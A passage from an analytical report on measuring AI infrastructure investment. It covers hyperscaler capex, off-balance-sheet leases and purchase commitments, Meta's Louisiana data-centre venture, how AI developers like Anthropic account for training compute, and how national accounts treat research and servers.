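Advance payments from customers have a similar effect. If the developer in the example paid its first two years of rent, $7 billion, on the opening day, the cloud company's free cash flow would be $3.5 billion higher that year and $3.5 billion lower the next year than with yearly payments. The cluster and the profit would be the same.

### From capex to computing power

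Even a consistent capex figure would include much that isn't AI compute. FactSet estimates that processors and servers will make up about 60% of the hyperscalers' data-centre capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. The rest goes to land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, storage and networks. FactSet estimates that spending on processors and servers will reach $380 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 amount. That is 55% of its $690 billion total for cash capex, but less than half of the $800 billion total that includes leases, so a share is hard to interpret unless the total is clear.

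Companies also split their spending in different ways. Microsoft divides it into short-lived and long-lived assets. Alphabet said in 2025 that about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and 40% to data centres and networking equipment. Alphabet therefore groups network switches with buildings, although switches wear out much faster. Applying one company's percentages to another's capital expenditure could easily put several billion dollars in the wrong category.

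Counting buildings distorts estimates of how many chips a company has, but not estimates of its AI infrastructure investment, which should include halls built for AI servers. Chip estimates should also allow for the gap between construction and use. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in July that the company can slow its orders of processors if demand weakens, because these have shorter lead times than buildings. Spending on long-lived assets can therefore rise one or two years before computing power does, and companies may end up installing fewer servers than planned.

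Not all servers are for AI either. Microsoft said that its spending on short-lived assets included ordinary processors for customers who use both AI and non-AI services. Its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, need these processors as well as graphics chips, so even a detailed invoice might not show which spending was for AI. Some purchases also replace machines at the end of their lives. A company that spent $10 billion on new servers and retired as many old ones would report the same capex as one that spent it all on expansion.

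Amazon is the clearest example of a company with non-AI capex because it also runs warehouses and a delivery network. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a research note by Federal Reserve staff, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) report that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, measured before depreciation. Their share of current spending is higher, since the total includes warehouses that Amazon built many years ago. Even so, Amazon's lead in the table is weak evidence that it bought the most AI chips.

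Equipment also produces nothing between delivery and installation. In its largest regions, Microsoft cut its "dock-to-live" time, from a chip's arrival at the loading dock to its first use, by nearly half during the year to June 2026. Faster installation adds computing power without adding capex. Microsoft also said that it added a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in the June quarter, a measure that doesn't depend on who owns the building or how accountants classify the lease. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for an AI campus, a gigawatt would cost $41 billion, the same as Microsoft's headline capex for the quarter. The match is mostly a coincidence, because part of the quarter's capex was for sites that will open later, and the gigawatt includes sites that Microsoft paid for earlier.

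### The Federal Reserve staff warning

Soto and colleagues (July 2026) treat hyperscalers' capital expenditure as one of the main available indicators of demand for AI infrastructure, but they warn that its level is hard to interpret because it includes spending unrelated to AI. They also warn that the headline figures may understate AI infrastructure investment by a growing amount, because hyperscalers increasingly lease data-centre capacity.

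Capex overstates investment in AI infrastructure when it includes unrelated assets, such as a new Amazon warehouse. It understates that investment when companies lease AI infrastructure instead of buying it, because a data centre that Microsoft takes on an operating lease does not count as capex.

Capex can overstate AI investment by including other spending and understate it by leaving out leased data centres. These two errors are unlikely to cancel for long. A hypothetical company has capex of $100 billion, of which $60 billion is for AI, and starts leasing another $10 billion of AI data centres. Its AI investment, including leases, is $70 billion, so capex overstates it by $30 billion. Two years later, capex is $150 billion, of which $110 billion is for AI, and the company leases another $50 billion of AI data centres. AI investment is now $160 billion, and capex understates it by $10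 billion.

In the example, capex grew by 50% while AI investment grew by 129%. Both errors contributed to the gap, because the non-AI share of spending shrank and leasing grew faster than purchases. So when AI's share of spending and the use of leases are both rising, capex can overstate the amount of AI investment but understate its growth. Rising component prices have the opposite effect on estimates of growth in computing power, because each dollar buys less of it.

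The size of the leasing error depends on which measure of capital expenditure is used. Soto and colleagues use purchases of property and equipment from the companies' quarterly filings, so their chart leaves out both finance and operating leases. For Microsoft's September 2025 quarter, this gives $19.4 billion instead of the $34.9 billion that includes finance leases. The chart includes some rented servers because it covers CoreWeave, which rents servers to other companies. It would not include a data centre that a property company or private fund built and let to a hyperscaler.

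## Commitments that are not yet on the balance sheet

A leased data centre that is still under construction does not appear on the tenant's balance sheet or in its capex. The tenant usually can't cancel, but the lease appears only in a footnote until the landlord hands over the building. Undelivered server orders also appear only in footnotes. At the five hyperscalers, these commitments now exceed reported debt. Some news reports call them hidden AI debt, a label that suggests the companies are investing far more than their capex shows.

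### Why signed contracts stay in the footnotes

A lease commences when the landlord makes the asset available to the tenant. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), a guide for investors, explains that for a data centre this means a finished hall with working cooling and power. A lease signed in 2026 on a hall that opens in 2029 therefore commences in 2029. Until then, the tenant discloses the undiscounted total of its future payments and a range of start dates and lease lengths. At handover, it records an asset and a debt at present value.

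A signed lease stays off the tenant's balance sheet until the landlord delivers the building, because until then the tenant has nothing to use and owes no rent. A purchase order works the same way. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) cites Alphabet's statement that its future cash commitments stay off the balance sheet because they depend on the other parties performing.

Suppose the parties in the running example sign their contracts in 2026 and the cluster opens in 2029. The cloud company rents the building for 15 years at $350 million a year and orders $10 billion of servers. The developer signs a service contract for five years of computing at $3.5 billion a year.

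| Contract | In the footnotes until 2029 | In the accounts from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's lease on the building | $5.25bn of uncommenced leases | Lease asset and debt of $3.4bn |
| Cloud company's order for servers | $10bn purchase commitment | $10bn of servers, counted as capex |
| Developer's service contract | $17.5bn purchase commitment | Running costs of $3.5bn a year |

The footnote amount for the building is about 50% larger than the debt that replaces it, because the footnote amount is not discounted to present value. At a 6% discount rate, a four-year lease enters the balance sheet at about 87% of its footnote value, a 15-year lease at 65% and a 20-year lease at 57%. Comparing uncommenced leases directly with reported debt therefore makes the leases look larger than they should.

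Only one of the two purchase commitments, the server order, becomes capex. Adding up all three contracts would also count the same $14 billion cluster more than once.

Servers go on the balance sheet when they are delivered, but depreciation starts only when they are ready for use, which can be some time later. According to Sean, on 30 September 2026 Alphabet had $145 billion of assets that were not yet ready for use, mostly technical infrastructure.

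Some rent appears in neither place because tenants leave out variable payments, such as charges for power and maintenance. *AI资本局*, 赵's summary of Morgan Stanley research, puts these payments at 30% of Alphabet's total lease cost and about 25% of Meta's.

### How large the commitments are

In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), the credit-rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of undiscounted lease commitments in the end-of-2025 filings of Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. Of this, $307 billion was for leases already running. The other $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier.

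Later counts are larger, partly because they include more. In July 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei estimated that the same five companies had $1.65 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments, compared with $1.35 trillion of reported debt, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*. In August the *Wall Street Journal* counted about $3 trillion for nine companies, according to 董 in *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*.

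| Count | Companies | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, filings for December 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle | All leases, of which $662bn uncommenced | $969bn |
| Nikkei, July 2026 | The same five | Off-balance-sheet commitments, including leases, chips and servers | $1.65tn |
| *Wall Street Journal*, August 2026 | Those five, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX | Uncommenced leases ($1.2tn) and purchase commitments ($1.9tn) | About $3tn |
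| Sean, November 2026 | The first five | Uncommenced leases only | $1.3tn |

The totals can't be read as a trend, because the middle two include purchase commitments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s covers four more companies. Uncommenced leases at the five hyperscalers form a consistent series. They rose from $662 billion at the end of 2025 to $1.09 trillion by early August, according to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026), and to $1.3 trillion in Sean's count of 22 November. In the September quarter, Meta's grew by 27.5% and Alphabet's by 53.2%.

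Three of the companies that the *Wall Street Journal* added, Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, design chips and pay others to make them. When Nvidia reserves factory capacity and memory, it is mostly buying inventory to sell, and some of the resulting chips will fill orders that the hyperscalers have also disclosed. The $3 trillion covers many years of payments, but 董 compares it with a single year of the nine companies' capex, about $600 billion in the past year. Meta, for example, had $454.5 billion of purchase commitments on 30 September, of which $121 billion falls due in 2027.

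None of these counts includes Anthropic, which had about $321 billion of uncommenced leases on 30 June 2026. Microsoft, the hyperscaler with the largest total, had slightly more on that date, at $329.1 billion according to BTW Media.

Purchase commitments are harder to compare than leases because companies count them differently. Sean gives the figures for 30 September 2026. Alphabet reports $802 billion for contracts with more than a year to run, using the maximum amount where the price or volume can vary. Open purchase orders and other shorter commitments bring the total to $924 billion. Meta's $454.5 billion and Amazon's $254 billion include only the minimum on variable contracts, and Amazon leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel. Microsoft gives no total. Alphabet may well have promised the most, but these differences make its lead look larger than it is.

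The commitments also include items that have little to do with AI, such as Alphabet's content licences and the hardware for Meta's headsets. Stanciuc describes Nikkei's $1.65 trillion as money tied up in special vehicles like those the energy company Enron used before it collapsed in 2001. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* attributes the increase in Nikkei's figure largely to data-centre leases, graphics chips and servers. Most of these commitments are ordinary contracts, though a few of the largest involve special vehicles.

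### Meta's Louisiana data centre

The best-known of those vehicles owns Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that it had put the project into a joint venture in which it owns 20% and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, own 80%. The venture expects to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network connections, excluding servers. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, received about $3 billion back, and manages the construction and the property. Blue Owl's side raised much of its money by selling $27.3 billion of bonds through a holding company, Beignet Investor, according to Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*.

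Meta is the campus's only tenant. It has committed about $12.3 billion for a first lease term of four years, starting in 2029, and can renew the leases for up to 20 years in total. The first-term rent would repay less than half of the bonds, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference if the campus is worth less than a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

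At the end of 2025, Meta had recorded no liability for the leases or the guarantee. When the leases start, Meta will record a liability of about $10.7 billion if it discounts the $12.3 billion at 6%. Whether anything more goes on the balance sheet depends on two tests that Moody's describes.

Rent for later terms counts only if Meta is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a chance of more than 70%. The guarantee counts only if a payout is "probable". A payout requires Meta to leave and the campus to be worth less than the threshold, so it can't be more likely than Meta leaving.

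Suppose Meta puts the chance of renewal at 60%, which is too low for the later rent to count. Even if the campus were certain to fall in value below the threshold, the chance of a payout would be only 40%, so a payout would not be probable either. Meta would record neither sum, although it would be certain to pay one of them. If "probable" also means about 70%, a common reading, both tests would fail in this case for any chance of renewal between 30% and 70%. If the campus has only an even chance of falling below the threshold, a payout is never probable, and both tests fail for any chance of renewal up to 70%.

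Renewing for four more years at the same rent would cost Meta another $12.3 billion. If Meta instead left in 2033, when the threshold had fallen to, say, $24 billion and the campus was worth $14 billion, it would owe $10 billion. Assuming a 60% chance of renewal, the expected payment is about $11.4 billion, and the recorded liability for it is zero. Meta would get four more years in the building for the rent but nothing for the $10 billion.

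Meta could be genuinely unsure whether it will renew. Moody's points out that the main equipment in a data centre lasts four to six years, so a tenant that renews must usually also pay to replace the equipment. If equipment makes up two thirds of the total cost, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for an AI campus, the $27 billion Louisiana site would hold about $54 billion of equipment. Meta can't know whether it will want to spend anything close to that in 2033.

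Meta's description of the contracts as operating leases is more puzzling. The 90% condition for a finance lease counts the whole guaranteed amount. If the campus is worth $27 billion when the leases start, a guarantee of about $17 billion at the end of the fourth year would meet it. The threshold could easily still be higher than that. The conditions attached to the guarantee may explain the classification, but Meta didn't spell them out in its announcement. The classification affects Meta's capex figure, which leaves out operating leases.

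Another judgement kept the venture itself off Meta's balance sheet. Under US rules, a company must include such a venture in its accounts if it directs the activities that most affect the venture's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits. Meta concluded that it did not meet this test. Its stake and its guarantee clearly expose it to losses, so its conclusion seems to rest on not directing those activities. If Meta had decided otherwise, the venture's construction spending would have counted as Meta's capex.

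Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), listed the decision as a critical audit matter, and the *Wall Street Journal* called this a red flag. McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, a newsletter article written with the research service Deep Quarry, disagrees. The label doesn't indicate whether the accounting is aggressive. The trade publication IFR accepts EY's approval of Meta's treatment but argues that the treatment is hard to reconcile with the risk that the bondholders believed they were taking. The bondholders lent largely because of Meta's promises, so IFR has a point about the economics even if Meta has applied the rules correctly.

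### Leased buildings and leased computing

The companies disclose uncommenced leases every quarter, so calling them hidden is too strong. Whether these leases are AI investment missing from capex depends on what the tenant is renting.

In Louisiana, Meta is renting buildings. If it fills them with $54 billion of equipment that it buys itself, its capex will include all of the chips but omit the $27 billion that the venture is investing, about a third of the site's total cost. This omission hardly matters for an estimate of AI compute. It matters more for an estimate of infrastructure investment, although national statisticians should record the construction as it happens. Moody's expects hyperscalers to take control of some leased sites in two or three years and then spend heavily on chips, so a large stock of building leases that have not yet commenced is a sign of future capex.

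Leased computing is different because the tenant may never buy anything, as with Anthropic's chip lease. 董 reports that the vehicle that owns the chips raised its money from investors including Apollo and Blackstone. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can lease the chips to somebody else or sell them, and Broadcom, as guarantor, covers any remaining shortfall. These chips are in neither Anthropic's capex nor any hyperscaler's, so a count based on the five companies' capex would miss them.

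Such guarantees covered about $70 billion in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that 董 cites. That is far less than the $1.3 trillion of uncommenced leases, but it may grow. Bank of America's strategists estimate that Broadcom's programme alone could carry $370 billion of senior debt by the middle of 2029.

The hyperscalers' own commitments are hard to divide between buildings and computing because Microsoft, Oracle and Meta give no separate figure for servers. Microsoft describes its uncommenced leases as primarily for data centres, and Oracle says that substantially all of its uncommenced leases relate to data-centre arrangements. Meta gives a single total for data centres, energy infrastructure, colocation and network infrastructure. 赵 reports Morgan Stanley's view that many uncommenced leases are long-term leases on data-centre shells, which are buildings without the computing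 equipment.

The length of the leases supports that view in some cases. Oracle's run for 15 to 19 years, and in July 2026 Meta signed about $68 billion of data-centre leases for 18 to 20 years, as BTW Media reports. Servers last five or six years, so these contracts must be mostly for buildings and power. A short lease is not necessarily for servers, though. Judged by its four-year term alone, the Louisiana lease could be mistaken for a server lease. For most of the total, companies give only a wide range of lease terms, such as one to 26 years at Alphabet, and don't indicate how much money falls at either end.

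Microsoft does not disclose how many megawatts of electrical capacity it has leased or the amount of leases due to start each year. The capacity is probably the most useful missing figure, because a forecaster could use it to estimate how many chips the buildings would hold.

Purchase commitments mix buying and renting even more. Meta's $454.5 billion covers cloud computing from other companies, servers and network equipment, electricity and consumer hardware. Meta's capex will include the servers when it pays for them but will never include the rented cloud computing. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) confirms that AI infrastructure accounts for most of the total but gives no further split. Some companies do report a figure for cloud computing. Morgan Stanley found $27 billion of cloud service agreements at Nvidia and $10 billion of cloud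 capacity arrangements at Oracle in filings from earlier in 2026.

Apart from the $454.5 billion, Meta has made a firm commitment to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing over five years, but it will owe less if the provider sells the capacity to somebody else. The contract therefore protects the provider's income more than it secures computing power for Meta.

### Do the rules work as intended?

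Companies have a good argument for keeping leases off the balance sheet until they start. If a tenant recorded a lease when it signed, its balance sheet would show buildings that don't exist yet. Some of Microsoft's uncommenced leases start as late as its 2034 fiscal year, and counting those data centres among its assets in 2026 would help nobody. The delay is especially useful for forecasting computing power, because chips start working much closer to the handover date than to the signing date.

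Defenders also point out that the vehicles are disclosed. The analyst Gil Luria told Bloomberg Law that Enron's offence was hiding its vehicles, not having them. Lenders certainly know about the Louisiana financing. The yield on its bonds rose from a low of 5.65% in autumn 2025 to about 6.95% by August 2026, according to 鲍 in *天量资本开支的“来源*, though some of the rise reflected higher interest rates generally.

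Meta says the four-year term gives it long-term strategic flexibility and the guarantee is a cost-efficient way to pay for that flexibility. John Lloyd of the investment firm Janus Henderson told reporters that guarantees like Broadcom's would cost money only in extreme conditions, such as a collapse in the growth of AI use. He thinks the companies are trying to finance these obligations, not hide them.

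Moody's accepts the wait until handover and adds leases to a company's debt only once they start, but it objects that the debt recorded from then on can be too low. American data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, and tenants generally recorded about as many years of rent as they expected to pay. The new leases are shorter, with a guarantee to reassure the landlord's lenders, so a tenant can record only four years of rent and stay for 20. Where Moody's thinks the reported debt is too low, it may add its own estimate of the likely renewals or guarantee payout.

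Rating agencies disagree on when to start counting leases as debt. Fitch waits until a lease begins, while S&P includes uncommenced leases that it considers debt in substance. S&P also treats Broadcom's guarantee as a debt-like obligation. The treatment of uncommenced leases makes a large difference because they totaled $662 billion at the end of 2025, equal to 113% of the five companies' debt as Moody's measured it. Moody's notes that the leases will add less than this to debt once the companies discount the payments.

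The companies are right about timing, but Moody's has the better argument about Louisiana. If nothing changes by 2029, the debt Meta records will be accurate only if it leaves after four years and owes nothing on the guarantee, and every other outcome would cost it more. Moody's wants companies to report material changes in the expected payout even when they consider a payout unlikely. An annual estimate would show investors whether the guarantee was becoming more expensive without requiring Meta to change its accounting.

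## Computing used for research: a company expense and a national investment

Once a computing contract starts, the accounting depends on what the developer uses the machines for. In the running example, the developer's research computing costs $2.1 billion a year. Its accountants deduct that sum from profit immediately, but statisticians should record it as investment because the knowledge gained from research can earn money for years.

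### Why companies charge research to profit at once

ASC 730, the US accounting standard for research and development (R&D), requires companies to expense nearly all R&D costs as they incur them. FASB adopted the rule in 1974, reasoning that a company can seldom tell, while it is spending the money, whether a project will pay off. The rule covers wages, materials and services from other companies, so it also covers rented computing for experiments and training.

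Equipment is the main exception. A company that buys machines for research records them as an asset if it could use them for something else later, and charges only the depreciation to R&D. AI servers usually qualify because the same chips can train a model or answer customers. If the developer in the example bought its servers, it would charge $1.2 billion of depreciation to research in the first year. Because it rents them, it charges about $1.4 billion for the research share of the servers.

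Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic has begun in some cases to buy, rather than rent, the chips for dedicated data centres that other companies operate. The cost of experiments on those chips will appear first as capex and then, over several years, as depreciation within R&D.

Companies that report under international standards follow IAS 38, which divides a project into a research phase and a development phase. They expense research costs. They must record development costs as an asset once they can show that finishing the product is technically feasible, that they intend to finish it, that they can use or sell it, how it will earn money, that they have the resources to complete it, and that they can measure its development cost reliably. A company that can't separate the two phases has to treat all the spending as research.

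Suppose that a third of the developer's research computing, $0.7 billion a year, goes into final training runs that meet all six conditions, and that each model lasts two years. In the first year the developer would expense $1.4 billion and write off half of the new asset, for a total charge of $1.75 billion instead of $2.1 billion. In the second year it would write off $0.35 billion from each of two models, and the charge would return to $2.1 billion. The choice of rule therefore has no lasting effect on profit if spending is steady, but it has a large effect if spending doubles every year, because the write-offs lag behind the spending.

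The amount that qualifies is probably small. Many experiments fail, and a developer often can't show that a model will work until most of the training run is over. Epoch AI has estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models.

US companies can also record computing costs as an asset under ASC 350-40, the standard on internal-use software. It covers software that a developer offers only over the internet, as most commercial AI models are. A developer training a new model has a weaker case for recording an asset than the company in Crowe's example that adapts an open model, because the developer may still be choosing between approaches when the model is nearly finished. The same GPU time could therefore be an asset for a bank that adapts a model and an expense for the developer that trained it.

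Even when a company capitalises training costs, its cash flow statement often lists the payments separately from purchases of property and equipment, so they can still be missing from published capex.

### What AI developers' accounts reveal

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, gave outsiders their first detailed view of its computing costs. Its capex in the first half of 2026 was $482 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports a more important figure, the $8.945 billion expense, which is nearly 19 times as large.

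That expense covers both research and serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) also cites from the accounts a $2.4 billion cost of revenue, which is the cost of serving customers, and $9.7 billion of R&D. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs. It can't be computing alone, because Anthropic's total computing bill was smaller, so it presumably includes researchers' pay.

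At most $2.4 billion of the computing spending can have been in the cost of revenue, so the rest, at least $6.5 billion, must be elsewhere in the accounts.

| Anthropic, first half of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2bn | $16.3bn |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.3bn | $8.9bn |
| Cost of revenue | About $1.0bn | $2.4bn |
| Computing outside the cost of revenue | At least $1.3bn | At least $6.5bn |

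Most, but not necessarily all, of that $6.5 billion was probably research. Anthropic had about $4.9 billion of other operating costs, such as selling and administration, and companies sometimes count the cost of serving free users as marketing. If all $6.5 billion was research, research took at least 73% of Anthropic's computing, compared with 60% in the running example.

The split also explains why Anthropic can look very profitable on one measure and unprofitable on another. Its margin is 85% after subtracting only the cost of revenue, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, but it made a loss of $693 million after subtracting all operating costs. If a quarter of the $6.5 billion had qualified as development costs, and Anthropic had written off a quarter of the resulting asset by June, it would have reported a profit of about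 $0.5 billion instead. Two developers with the same business could therefore report results more than $1 billion apart for a single half-year.

Anthropic also publishes a ratio of revenue to computing expense, which it calls compute efficiency. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Sacra warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin because the expense includes computing that doesn't serve customers. A developer could raise its ratio by running fewer experiments.

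The expense also does not show how much computing a developer used. Anthropic's computing expense rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter expense was for short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. If the short-term capacity cost 50% more, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, its use of computing grew by a little under half while its expense grew by about three quarters. A forecaster who used the expense to measure computing power would then have considerably overstated the growth.

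OpenAI's accounts are harder to read. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited statement for 2025 public, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that the *Financial Times* verified his reporting. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of the costs, and about 81% of the cost of revenue, went to Microsoft. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, but it also took a share of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, so not all of the nearly $17 billion was for computing. The totals set an upper limit on what OpenAI paid Microsoft for computing, but they don't show how much of that was for research and how much was for serving customers.

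A rule that FASB issued in 2024 may produce better figures. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, listed US companies must break down each main expense line into employee pay, depreciation and a few other categories, and describe what remains. If a developer reports $10 billion of R&D expense, including $3 billion of pay and $1 billion of depreciation, an outsider could infer that most of the other $6 billion is rented computing. The rule does not require companies to report that rent separately.

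### Research, AI and data as national assets

Until 2008 the System of National Accounts (SNA) treated research as intermediate consumption, much as company accountants treat it as an expense. The 2008 edition reclassified it as gross fixed capital formation, and BEA made the same change in 2013. The reasoning is that companies do research to gain knowledge they can use repeatedly, so the result is more like a machine than like electricity, which is used up.

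Few companies sell their research, so statisticians seldom have a market price for it. By convention they value it at the sum of its costs, including the cost of projects that fail. The SNA classes research as intermediate consumption only if it brings its owner no economic benefit. In effect, statisticians treat a company's research as one project in which returns from the successes cover the costs of the failures. This suits AI research quite well, because a developer may run hundreds of small experiments to settle the design of one model.

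A research asset that a company makes for itself is own-account investment. Suppose the developer pays its research staff $1 billion a year on top of the $2.1 billion it spends on research computing, which is roughly the ratio that Anthropic's accounts suggest. In its company accounts, the research reduces profit by $3.1 billion. In the national accounts, the developer produces an asset worth $3.1 billion and uses up $2.1 billion of computing services to make it, so it adds $1 billion of value. The cloud company and its suppliers add the other $2.1 billion. Investment rises by $3.1 billion, and GDP rises by the same amount if none of the inputs are imported.

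Highfill and colleagues give a simpler case. A telecommunications company develops an AI customer-service program with its own staff, spending $50 on research and then $50 on software development. The company does not sell the program, but BEA still records $50 of investment in R&D and $50 in software, and GDP rises by $100. BEA does not treat AI itself as a type of asset, so AI enters the accounts through the software, research and equipment that go into it.

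The same logic holds under the 2025 SNA, which classes AI systems as a kind of computer software that statisticians should show separately within that category. A company's spending on a trained model should therefore count as investment whether statisticians record it under research or software, as long as they record it only once. The economists Korinek and McKelvey also treat training as investment, in what they call "model capital".

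Treating data as an asset is a larger change. Unlike the 2008 standard, the 2025 standard counts data as investment when a company collects it for its own use. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) presents experimental BEA estimates in which including data raises average US economic growth from 2002 to 2024 by about 0.07 percentage points a year. The United Nations has asked countries to adopt the new treatment in 2029 or 2030.

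Little of an AI developer's own data is likely to appear in the new category. To count as a data asset, data must be useful for more than a year and must not serve a purpose the accounts already cover, such as research. A retailer that stores its sales records to plan deliveries would have a data asset. If a developer pays people to write and grade examples for training a model, that spending would probably count as research instead. The rule keeps statisticians from counting the same spending twice.

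The case for capitalising AI training is strong for experiments but weaker for final training runs. A developer may replace a model within a year, too soon for it to count as an investment asset, which is a reasonable objection to capitalising any training. But training methods, data and experimental findings carry over into the next model. A final training run mainly produces the model itself, though developers also use old models to produce training data for new ones.

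This is nearly the opposite of the company rule. Under IAS 38, a developer has a better case for capitalising the cost of the final run, which it can link to a product, and has to expense the experiments, which it can't. On the economic argument, there is a stronger case for treating the experiments as a lasting asset than the final run.

### Why GDP can count the servers and the research

Over five years, the developer's research computing costs $10.5 billion. National accounts that follow the SNA should record that sum as investment in research, in addition to the $10 billion that the cloud company invested in servers. The cluster's building and the developer's research staff would add to the total, but they don't affect the argument.

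The two entries overlap because the developer's rent pays for the servers. Three fifths of the servers' cost, or $6 billion, is also counted in the $10.5 billion of research. The other $4.5 billion covers the research share of the building, power and operating staff, along with the cloud company's profit on the servers.

GDP can include both the servers and the research because it measures production in each period, before deducting wear on equipment. The servers were made in the first year, and the cloud company and the developer produced the research over five years. An oven and the bread a bakery makes with it are both in GDP for the same reason. Net domestic product deducts depreciation, which in this case would be $2 billion a year for the servers.

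Following the value of the assets makes this easier to see:

| End of year | Total investment recorded | Value of servers left | Research assets, ignoring ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cluster opens) | $10.0bn | $10bn | $0 |
| 1 | $12.1bn | $8bn | $2.1bn |
| 2 | $14.2bn | $6bn | $4.2bn |
| 3 | $16.3bn | $4bn | $6.3bn |
| 4 | $18.4bn | $2bn | $8.4bn |
| 5 | $20.5bn | $0 | $10.5bn |

As the servers wear out, part of their value passes into the research and part into the products the developer sells to customers. The last two columns never total more than $10.5 billion, so the economy never owns $20.5 billion of these assets.

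The second column therefore overstates how much money has gone into AI. Its $20.5 billion total counts $6 billion of servers twice, and the total without the overlap is $14.5 billion. Adding equipment investment to research investment is correct for GDP but wrong for a total of "AI investment". This is easy to miss because both numbers come from the same official tables.

If the servers are imported, the $10 billion adds nothing to GDP in the first year, but the research still adds to GDP as the developer does it. Part of the build-out's effect on GDP then comes after the servers arrive, and statisticians will miss it unless they measure the research.

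### Whether BEA's methods catch the cost of training

BEA measures research and in-house software in different ways, and training a model could count as either. It measures research by spending. Highfill and colleagues explain that its research estimates come mainly from three annual National Science Foundation (NSF) surveys, which cover businesses and universities.

BEA measures software that companies write for themselves by adding up estimated costs, starting with labour. Santiago Calderón describes the method for data, which is similar. BEA multiplies the number of employees in each occupation (E) by their average wage (W) and by the share of their time spent making the asset (τ). It then adds up the results across occupations and multiplies the total by a mark-up (α) for other costs, such as equipment, rent and electricity, which gives α × Σ(τ × W × E).

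For data, the mark-up is the ratio of total output to employees' pay in two industries: data processing and hosting, and computer programming. It is the same for every company in a given year. This method is sensible for most in-house software, because programmers' time is the largest cost and other costs rise and fall roughly with it.

It works badly when the largest cost is rented computing. Suppose that BEA recorded the developer's research as own-account software, and that the mark-up was 2. The estimate would be $2 billion, twice the $1 billion of pay, although the research cost $3.1 billion. Now suppose that the developer doubles its research computing in the second year and hires nobody:

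| Developer's research | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pay | $1.0bn | $1.0bn | 0% |
| Rented computing | $2.1bn | $4.2bn | 100% |
| Actual cost | $3.1bn | $5.2bn | 68% |
| Estimate with a mark-up of 2 | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | 0% |
| Estimate with a mark-up of 3 | $3.0bn | $3.0bn | 0% |

A mark-up of 3 gives almost the right figure for the first year but leaves out $2.2 billion in the second. A better average mark-up can correct the level, but no fixed mark-up can capture growth in computing when the number of staff stays the same. This is a realistic problem for a wage-based method, since Anthropic's computing expense nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

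The mark-up changes from year to year, so it would rise and recover some of the missing cost if AI companies' computing bills raised the average ratio of output to pay in the industries that BEA uses. But BEA would apply the higher mark-up to every company's programmers, including those at banks and retailers that rent no GPUs, so part of the AI spending would appear as other companies' software.

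The survey method avoids this weakness because a company reporting its research spending should include computing, and AI developers already put most of their computing under R&D in their own accounts. If the developer in the example answers the survey that way, BEA's data will include the full $3.1 billion for the first year and $5.2 billion for the second. The largest developers' training costs are therefore more likely to be in US investment figures than the wage method alone would suggest.

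The surveys are less useful for measuring how much of that investment is AI. The NSF first asked about AI research in its 2019 business survey, when 2,590 companies reported some. According to *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), it has not asked the question consistently since. The surveys are also annual, so estimates for recent quarters must rely on older answers or other indicators, a disadvantage when spending can nearly double between quarters.

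BEA could also double-count projects that mix research with software development, or miss part of them. For data assets, it guards against double-counting by adjusting its estimates of how workers spend their time. If workers in an occupation spend 40% of their time making data assets, but 20% of them mainly do research, BEA lowers the 40% to 32%. That adjustment applies only to labour, so it can't divide a GPU bill between research and software development.

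The gap is most likely at companies that aren't AI developers. A bank that rents $50 million of GPU time to adapt an open model, with a team that costs $5 million, may classify the project as software development and leave it out of its response to a research survey. With a mark-up of 2 on the team's cost, BEA would record $10 million of software investment for a project that cost $55 million.

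## Cloud services in the national accounts

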